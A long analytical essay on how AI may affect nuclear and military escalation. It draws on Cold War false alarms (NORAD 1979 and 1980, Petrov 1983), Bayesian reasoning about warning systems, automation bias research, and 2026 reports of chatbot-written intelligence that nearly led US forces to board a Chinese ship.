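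AI can also make military signals harder to read. Cold War strategists often pictured escalation as a ladder, and Herman Kahn's had 44 rungs. Johnson expects AI to add new rungs and shortcuts, because rivals have no shared understanding of where drone swarms or AI-assisted cyberattacks belong. Serbian leaders and NATO planners had the same problem with cruise missiles in 1995. Uncrewed forces also put fewer of a government's own people at risk. A government that puts its sailors in danger shows that it cares about the outcome, but if it sends drone boats instead, rivals may not be able to tell whether it is determined, bluffing or running a routine patrol.

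After an incident, the other side must judge whether anyone intended it. Horowitz observes that software accidents are especially hard to explain to an adversary, and outsiders can't see how much autonomy a system had. A government whose drone fires by mistake will say it malfunctioned, but a government that ordered the shot might say the same, so the rival may discount the apology and keep its estimate of p high. People cause this confusion too. In 1962 Kennedy believed Moscow had ordered the attack on the U-2, while Khrushchev wrote as if the Cubans had fired. Moscow could, however, ask its own generals to explain their reasoning.

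Third parties make the problem harder. In one of Johnson's examples, an outsider disguises a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and equipment its leaders rely on to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons). The victim blames its main rival and takes the attack as preparation for a first strike.

### Does AI raise the risk overall?

Johnson concludes that AI strengthens each of Posen's causes of unintended escalation by giving conventional weapons more reach, flooding leaders with information and leaving them less time. Armed forces that rely on digital systems also have an incentive to attack before an enemy disables those systems. Johnson also draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Chinese leaders who feared losing Taiwan, or North Korean leaders who feared losing power, might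 accept dangers that they would refuse in calmer times.

Johnson's best evidence is that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections. Cold War governments argued in much the same way over a supposed missile gap. If Beijing believes American software can find its launchers, it may act on that belief even if the software can't.

The historical cases are weaker. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2019, false stories and doctored images spread on social media during an Indian election campaign. Johnson writes that they inflamed calls for retaliation and, in a shorter version of the article for the Modern War Institute, that the resulting anger led to India's military retaliation against Pakistan. But the attack had already given India a motive to retaliate, and neither version shows that AI changed the outcome.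 Johnson also acknowledges that nobody has tested how these techniques would work in a nuclear crisis.

Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks a nuclear state's willingness to hand dangerous tasks to AI depends mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. A state that trusts its submarines to survive has little reason to do so, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a sudden attack may accept an unreliable machine because it is fast. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons also fits this argument, since Russia regards its conventional forces as inferior to America's.

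Autocrats who distrust their own officers have a further motive to automate, because a machine leaves fewer people able to disobey a launch order. Horowitz therefore expects some autocracies to take greater risks with nuclear automation.

The danger also depends on timing, and is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to put a system into service while it still has faults. Horowitz describes an early period in which people overrate a new technology and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss what it fails to flag. Disappointment or accidents then lead them to trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance.

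Horowitz argues against alarm partly on the grounds that armed forces want weapons that work, test them carefully and dislike losing control of them. In his January 2026 memorandum, however, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, which is hard to reconcile with such caution. Enthusiasm for AI in battle management does not necessarily extend to nuclear launch, but a conventional system rushed into service could still threaten a rival's nuclear forces.

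Horowitz and Johnson could both be right, because Horowitz asks how a state with a given level of confidence will use AI, while Johnson is more concerned with how a rival's AI will affect that confidence. If China lost confidence in its ability to retaliate because it feared American tracking, it might adopt automated responses that it would otherwise have rejected. Horowitz is right that nobody yet has the evidence to measure the overall effect. Johnson makes a good case that AI could strengthen each of Posen's mechanisms, but not that the total risk has already risen.

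### When AI could make a crisis safer

AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and a warning centre needs ten of them to work out what it has detected. Software that does the job in four leaves the leaders 21 minutes instead of 15. Horowitz thinks that such a gain could allow slower, more careful thought and ease the pressure to act on a false warning. But a government might use the extra minutes to prepare its own missiles, so the benefit depends on its procedures for using the time.

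Software that detects more bombers only by also reacting to more seagulls, to use Schelling's example, does not make anyone safer. Schelling accepted that money and ingenuity could reduce missed attacks and false alarms at the same time, and good pattern recognition might do so. This would be difficult to prove. There is no large collection of data from real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train the software on simulations, and an enemy might find ways to deceive it.

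Despite the general caution, Johnson thinks better early warning could especially help countries that lack the satellites and radars of the United States and Russia. China might become better at telling whether an approaching American weapon was nuclear or conventional, and so be less likely to mistake one for the other when responding. The United States could benefit too. Schelling compared rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

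AI may help with arms control too. Johnson suggests using image recognition to watch missile factories and test ranges, and software that spots unusual activity to detect cheating. These tools would reduce the need for inspectors inside sensitive sites. More reliable knowledge of a rival's forces could lower each side's estimate of p long before a crisis. But software good enough to count mobile launchers for a treaty may also help an attacker find them. Johnson also recommends using AI to search for weaknesses in one's own command networks, which does not expose a rival's weapons in this way.

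Horowitz sees a possible benefit in uncrewed nuclear submarines or bombers. They could keep some weapons at sea or in the air for months, which might make a country with few nuclear weapons more confident that it could retaliate. But control would be weaker, because no crew would be aboard to question a mistaken order or notice that something was wrong.

Even a good warning program helps only if people trust it when they should. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available, and their army probably fought worse as a result. Officers who have experienced false alarms may likewise distrust a program that has become reliable, and ignore it when it correctly indicates that no attack is coming.

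## False warnings and the people who doubted them

Officers at American warning centres dealt with false alarms almost every day during the Cold War. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that in 1979 these officers held 1,544 conference calls about routine events and 78 about possible threats to North America. Satellites detected rocket motors by their heat, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. A few false alarms escalated much further, and although people caught the error each time, some had far better evidence than others.

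### A simulated attack in November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain, analysed satellite and radar data. It sent the results to the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November 1979 the screens showed a mass Soviet attack.

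In *NORAD False Alarm*, the White House aide Odom (1979) passed on Defence Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter describing the response. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but within a minute officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the one that brings in the president, and the officers ruled the warning false in under six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a short air force history entry, says NORAD's own assessment took eight minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on alert.

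The false alarm happened while engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack. The simulation somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the more familiar account, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion.

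Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, apparently believed one such warning. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recalled Brzezinski telling him that an aide had called at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this call to November 1979, but the hour fits the next serious alarm better.

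### A faulty chip in June 1980

To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980 a chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD couldn't see the mistake because it had no display of its outgoing messages.

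*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified accounts that disagree in places. At 2.25 a.m. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. At 2.27 the duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, the screen went blank and the crews shut the engines down, but at 2.31 the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2.37 the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

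Every command post soon concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Yet at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the conference was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, since the call set off further emergency procedures and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The alert ended at 2.58.

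Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings came back. Strategic Air Command started its engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. It stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call ended.

The chip meets the definition of an unintended actor. Nobody had decided that a line-checking message should send crews to nuclear bombers, and a foreign government could have read the alert as preparation for war. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were equally good. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Carter's officials called Brezhnev's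 message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the sensor data before alerting the crews.

### Five missiles in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that had to validate such warnings. Relations were tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

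*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) gives a likely cause of the false alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most natural background light. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line. High clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensors, and the computer misidentified the glare as rocket exhaust.

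Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, mostly because he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system had flaws. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* reports that radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. This was weak evidence, because ground radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The American officers in 1979 and 1980 could check a processed display against satellites that would have detected a launch almost at once, whereas Petrov's doubtful reading came from the satellites themselves.

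Horowitz probably overstates how easily nuclear war could have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. The alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff, and several levels of command stood between Petrov's bunker and any decision. Soviet forces at the time planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, so even leaders who believed the warning would most likely have issued only a preliminary order to get ready. Petrov didn't know how they would react, though, and it took courage to insist that the computer was wrong. Investigators later criticized him for not writing everything down at the time. In an interview quoted in *Nuclear Near Miss*, from Johnson's Russia List, Petrov said that if he had received an award, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the fault.

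### RYAN and Able Archer 83

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, also began looking for signs of attack through a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers in Western capitals had to watch for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said he and his colleagues did not expect an attack. They reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports alarmed Moscow further.

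The KGB also used a computer model that weighed some 40,000 factors and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, according to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which oversees American intelligence. The KGB thought the country was safe at 60 per cent, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45. A single number like this can look objective to a leader who never sees how the model's designers chose the factors and weights.

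In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Bunk's *The Year The World Almost Blew Up* presents the most alarming account, in which Soviet leaders nearly ordered a full pre-emptive strike, missiles went on standby, submarines moved to their launch positions, and aircraft in East Germany and Poland waited on runways with their engines running. The 1990 review was less dramatic but still concluded that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without realising it. In 1984, however, American analysts had judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that RYAN was not yet fully working in 1983 and that Warsaw Pact intelligence understood that Able Archer was only an exercise.

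There is good evidence that some Soviet air units raised their readiness, but historians have found no record of Soviet leaders debating a first strike that week. Most likely, parts of the Soviet military took precautions against a surprise attack that the leadership did not expect. These precautions could still have been dangerous if NATO had matched them. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level.

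### What an alarm is worth

How much anyone should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Call that prior probability q. If the system detects a share d of real attacks and raises a false alarm in a share f of the periods without one, then

chance that an alarm is real = d × q / [d × q + f × (1 − q)]

Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks (d) and raises a false alarm in 1 out of every 1,000 periods without an attack (f). Suppose also that in calm times an attack begins in 1 period out of 100,000. Over ten million periods, the system would catch 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

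If a crisis raised the prior to 1 in 100, then 10,000 periods would contain 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about ten false alarms. An alarm would have a 91 per cent chance of being real, far above the point at which, in Schelling's logic, a frightened government gains by striking first (60 per cent in the earlier example). The system would be no more accurate than before, but people would have more reason to believe it because an attack was already fairly likely. They would believe it just as readily if they had only persuaded themselves that an attack was likely, and a programme like RYAN could have that effect. If the true prior were still 1 in 100,000, leaders would feel 91 per cent sure that an attack was under way when the chance was 1 per cent.

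A second sensor can correct this if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. In the calm case, an equally good second sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only ten of the 10,000 false ones. When both sensors give an alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. If the second sensor uses some of the same data, or the same model, and so repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain and the chance rises only to about 2 per cent.

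A second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing, provided it could have detected an attack. In the crisis case, that result lowers the probability of an attack from 91 per cent to about 9. American officers made this check in 1979 and 1980. Petrov could not yet make it, because at that point his radars would have detected nothing even if missiles were coming.

American designers tried to make their warning systems independent by having them detect different physical signs of an attack. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor, and radars track the missile itself. But counting the screens that agree is a poor way to judge how much evidence there is. In 1979 several command posts displayed the same attack because they were all receiving NORAD's data, so together they had one piece of evidence. Many KGB stations could likewise report signs of war because Moscow had sent them all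 the same list of signs to look for.

The random errors of June 1980 were easier to recognise because the command posts received different numbers. If the faulty chip had sent them all the same plausible number, officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt.

### Machine learning in early warning

Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that people wrote, could reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat pattern of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or spot readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors is a promising use because equipment failures caused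 several of the known false alarms. A monitor that checked NORAD's outgoing messages against its incoming data would have caught the 1980 fault, though simple software could have done that too.

If such tools cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 without missing more attacks, an alarm in calm times would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real, instead of 1 per cent. Engineers could test the false alarm rate well, because sensors record enormous amounts of ordinary data on real clouds, satellites and fires. Test launches show what a single missile looks like, but engineers would still have to rely on simulations to estimate the detection rate for a mass attack.

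A program can also be confidently wrong in rare conditions. One trained without examples of sunlight reflecting off high clouds at the angle seen in 1983 might have labelled the glare a launch with a high confidence score. Older systems made similar errors. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written on 3 October 1979, notes that one of three radars on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that day that a missile would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. In the crisis example, if unfamiliar conditions raised the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, an alarm would be real only 9 per cent of the time, but officers relying on the tested rate would still put the chance at 91 per cent.

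An adversary can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. SIPRI warns that attacks on the integrity of a machine-learning system could cause it to make critical errors about threats. The false alarm rate measured on natural data is then of little use to officers, because the adversary is choosing the inputs. Deception can also hide an attack. Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether controllers who were good at recognising stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of such data.

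AI could also make the sensors less independent. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts miss. If officers see only the combined assessment, they can no longer make the comparison that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. They would need to see the raw readings as well, and agreement between two programs trained on the same simulated attacks should not count as independent confirmation. Podvig imagines the duty officers of 1980 facing an AI-generated assessment instead of a row of odd numbers. A call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the program reached its conclusion either.

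In the United States, this is mostly a future problem. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that using AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority than using it in planning and intelligence, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications.

### Safeguards or luck

Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the warning system "corrects errors" before they spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater likewise found that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. Starting the bombers' engines protected them from destruction on the ground, and an attack would have required many further steps, all under senior leaders' control. GAO was more concerned and wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", which is a weaker claim than saying they nearly caused a war.

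The absence of war after the three alarms does not show that the risk was low, just as surviving Schelling's round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. If each alarm had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, there would have been a 73 per cent chance of avoiding war all three times. Historians can also study an alarm only if people survived to investigate it.

How officers discovered the errors is better evidence. In the American cases, they could read separate sensors directly, and this safeguard exposed the contradiction within minutes. Podvig still objects that a human in the loop guarantees little, since the operators kept following their checklists even though they had sensor data showing no attack. In the Soviet case, the first defence was one officer's idea of what a real attack would look like. It would have failed if the clouds had produced 500 apparent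 launches instead of five. Higher levels of command might well have caught the error, but the incident did not test them.

According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials learned too little because they blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes instead of their own design of the system. A false alarm could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation. The Union of Concerned Scientists also says the relatively low tension of 1979 made people sceptical from the start. Nobody launched an attack in response to the false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, so calm was not always necessary, but the warning technology of 1962 was slower and less connected. By the late 1970s, according to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, American planners had added an option to launch while under attack, which weakened the older safeguard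 of waiting for confirmation.

In 1985 GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that NORAD had dealt with the known causes of its false alarms, but that false reports continued.

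## When AI-written intelligence drives a decision

Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing processed displays with the data from the sensors behind them. Someone reading an intelligence report usually has only the written conclusion and must trust that the writer checked the evidence. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a report written with a chatbot's help, and aircraft were already in the air when officials reviewed the evidence.

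### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that placed components of a nuclear weapons programme aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The military quickly made plans to intercept the ship. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident on 18 September, several months after it happened.

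Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of the report's origin. An analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters for American commando forces, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts of communications and other electronic signals from government databases, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

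All of this rests on anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. According to a CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military planes were in the air. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The four may also have heard about the episode from the same colleagues or internal review, in which case their accounts are not independent.

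No official has publicly confirmed or denied the story. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, did not immediately reply either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The World Socialist Web Site, an outlet fiercely hostile to American foreign policy, noted on 21 September that neither government had commented (*US military AI hallucination "almost started a war" with China*, 2026). Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quoted academics and technologists but no official.

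CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told the network that the two are not necessarily very different. The published accounts also leave out the ship's name, the rank of whoever approved the interception, and how long the report had been circulating. Most importantly, nobody has explained what made officials look again. If a required review caught the error, the system worked, though late, but if one person happened to find the report odd, the next false report may get through.

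One source's claim that the incident "almost started a war" is probably too strong. A boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, and a death on either side would have made it much worse, but leaders in Washington and Beijing would still have had several chances to hold back. If CNN's sources are right, the chatbot still meets the definition of an unintended actor, because China could have read the interception as an escalation and nobody had decided that a chatbot's reading of a manifest should trigger the operation. The operation was cancelled once officials stopped believing the claim about the cargo, which is also good evidence of the chatbot's influence.

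### From a wrong answer to aircraft in the air

News reports called the chatbot's mistake a hallucination, the usual term for a language model's confident invention, but the chatbot may instead have drawn a bad conclusion from a real entry in the manifest. Vacuum pumps and high-strength tubes, for example, are used in both uranium enrichment and ordinary factories. Checking the manifest would expose an invented item. A bad inference is harder to catch because the item is there, and only someone who knows the trade can tell that it is probably innocent. The World Socialist Web Site had "no doubt" that the analyst's prejudices influenced the answer. Models do tend to go along with leading questions, but nobody has published what the analyst asked.

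An error like this becomes more dangerous when its origin and uncertainty disappear. Suppose the chatbot had to make three guesses: that a manifest entry referred to a certain machine part (70 per cent likely), that the part was of a grade suitable for nuclear work (50 per cent, if the first guess was right) and that the buyer was a weapons programme (40 per cent, if both were right). The chance that all three were correct is

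0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

In an honest report, analysts would put the chance at about one in seven and identify the weakest of the three guesses behind that estimate. Listing only the nuclear components on board would hide all three guesses. American analytic standards already require analysts to describe their sources and explain their uncertainty, but an analyst who received only the chatbot's conclusion would have had little to describe.

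Once such a report is in a database, later reports that repeat its claim can also seem to confirm it. A second headquarters might ask its own chatbot about the ship, and that chatbot might find the first report and repeat the claim. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it long predates AI. Nobody has said it happened in this case. But a program that searches many databases and returns a single paragraph makes it easy to mistake one source for two, just as several command posts displayed the same faulty data in 1979.

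Schuler writes that the report's standard format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Format used to be a rough but useful sign of effort, because an analyst who had spent a day writing a report had probably spent part of that day examining the evidence. AI can put a wrong answer into the same format in seconds. A commander who received a pasted chatbot reply would have known to ask about it, so the analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first.

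After that, the operation was hard to stop. A moving ship may soon be out of reach, so delay seems risky, and an accusation about nuclear weapons seems to justify acting on weak evidence. Suppose a commander thinks that letting a real shipment through would be ten times as bad as boarding an innocent ship. If those are the only two choices, boarding looks better whenever the report has more than a 1 in 11 (about 9 per cent) chance of being true, so the commander would board even at 14 per cent. A commander given a report that sounds certain has no reason to look for a third choice, but one who knew that six in seven such reports were wrong would have looked for one, such as following the ship while someone reread the manifest.

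Nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons, but those promises do not cover AI-written intelligence, such as a report on cargo. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the larger worry is that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions. It therefore recommends that governments examine conventional platforms and sensors as well as nuclear systems. A confrontation between American and Chinese ships could raise the alert level of both countries' nuclear forces even if neither arsenal used AI.

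### Why people accept a machine's answer

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simulated flight task. Every student had instruments that were always correct. Some also had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students took that action about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments contradicted the recommendation.

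*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment much closer to military work, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system that was described as either more or less thoroughly tested, and participants could change their answers. Those who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected how much they relied on AI.

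These participants were ordinary members of the public who faced no consequences for picking the wrong aircraft. Intelligence analysts have more training and more to lose, so the figures don't measure how often analysts defer to AI. But the pattern is a warning for an army that gives millions of people access to chatbots and a short course in using them, since many may learn just enough to be overconfident. Torres (2026) reports in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* that, according to several of CNN's sources, younger analysts tend to rely on AI uncritically.

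A more recent trial suggests that professional skill and some AI training do not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with diagnostic advice from a language model that they were free to ignore. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received sound advice throughout and scored 85 per cent on average. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73 per cent. The trial was small and in a different profession, but it tested how experts respond to fluent prose that is partly wrong, which is the situation that matters here.

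Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, thinks the ship incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who passed on a machine's conclusion without catching the error, though haste or a badly worded question could also have led to the mistake. But automation bias does not explain why the commanders accepted the finding. They apparently did not know that AI had produced it, so they were trusting a colleague and a familiar kind of document. Teaching them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the document had shown that AI was involved.

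Users can also over-rely on a system whose error rate they know. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. According to the magazine, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the program despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants. If the magazine is right, Lavender differs from the chatbot because commanders had decided that its output should lead to strikes. Each soldier's approval still formally counted as human control, even if it changed very little.

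### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to Keating. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of children killed at an estimated 120.

Outdated information is the best-supported explanation. According to an NPR transcript in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, a preliminary military investigation had reached that conclusion by March, and nobody had confirmed a role for AI. The Los Angeles Times later reported two central failures, according to The Decoder. People had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and the military's targeting systems did not share information with one another. The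 analyst's information did not reach the people who approved the strike.

Whether AI contributed is much less clear. Maven helped American forces strike about 1,000 targets that day, and Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly ran inside it, but this does not show that either program proposed the school as a target or classified it as a military building. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26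 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Others blame people alone. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that the missile almost certainly hit the coordinates it was given, and that the main problem was how close the school stood to a military site. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of the strike, but former American officials later gave Semafor a similar assessment. An accurate hit would rule out a guidance failure, but it would not explain how the school got on the target list.

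Maven might have passed on an old database entry unchanged, adding no error of its own. But its failure to flag the entry could still matter if people were relying on it to warn them about out-of-date targets. To decide whether Maven was an unintended actor, investigators would need to know what it displayed, whether it had access to the analyst's note or newer images, and whether a warning would have stopped the strike.

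The pace of the campaign made such a warning more important. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check the age of the evidence for one target, 1,000 targets require 500 hours, or about 21 people working round the clock for a day. Planners had probably checked many targets before the war began. But if a force uses software to strike ten times as many targets and the share of bad entries stays the same, it will make ten times as many mistakes and need ten times as much checking to find them.

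Palantir has since upgraded Maven, and the changes are meant to make it review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target, according to a September Bloomberg report that Keating summarises. This does not prove that Maven caused the strike, since a company may fix a weakness that an accident revealed in someone else's work. The review should help if newer information is in a database that Maven can search, but it would miss a note in a separate system and offer little protection if Maven only read the same old records twice. If engineers connect the systems, AI could be very good at this kind of review, because a program can compare thousands of target entries with recent images and analysts' notes in a night and list every conflict for a person to resolve.

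### Bad intelligence before AI

Governments acted on false intelligence long before chatbots existed, and two American mistakes involving China closely resemble the cases of 2026. In 1993, American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship, which waited for weeks in international waters. Saudi inspectors then searched it with American advisers present and found no such chemicals, but the United States declined to apologise.

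In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency nearby but had used a crude method to locate it. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target but failed to stop the strike. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and many Chinese people never believed the bombing was an accident.

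Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Schneider described a bad officer as one who doesn't tell colleagues how uncertain the data are and may never have asked where they came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of the data behind it.

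No step in the ship incident required AI, since a careless analyst could have misread the manifest without it and written an equally misleading report. An argument that AI poses a new danger must therefore rest on how it changes how fast such errors are made, how many there are, and how easily they can be traced.

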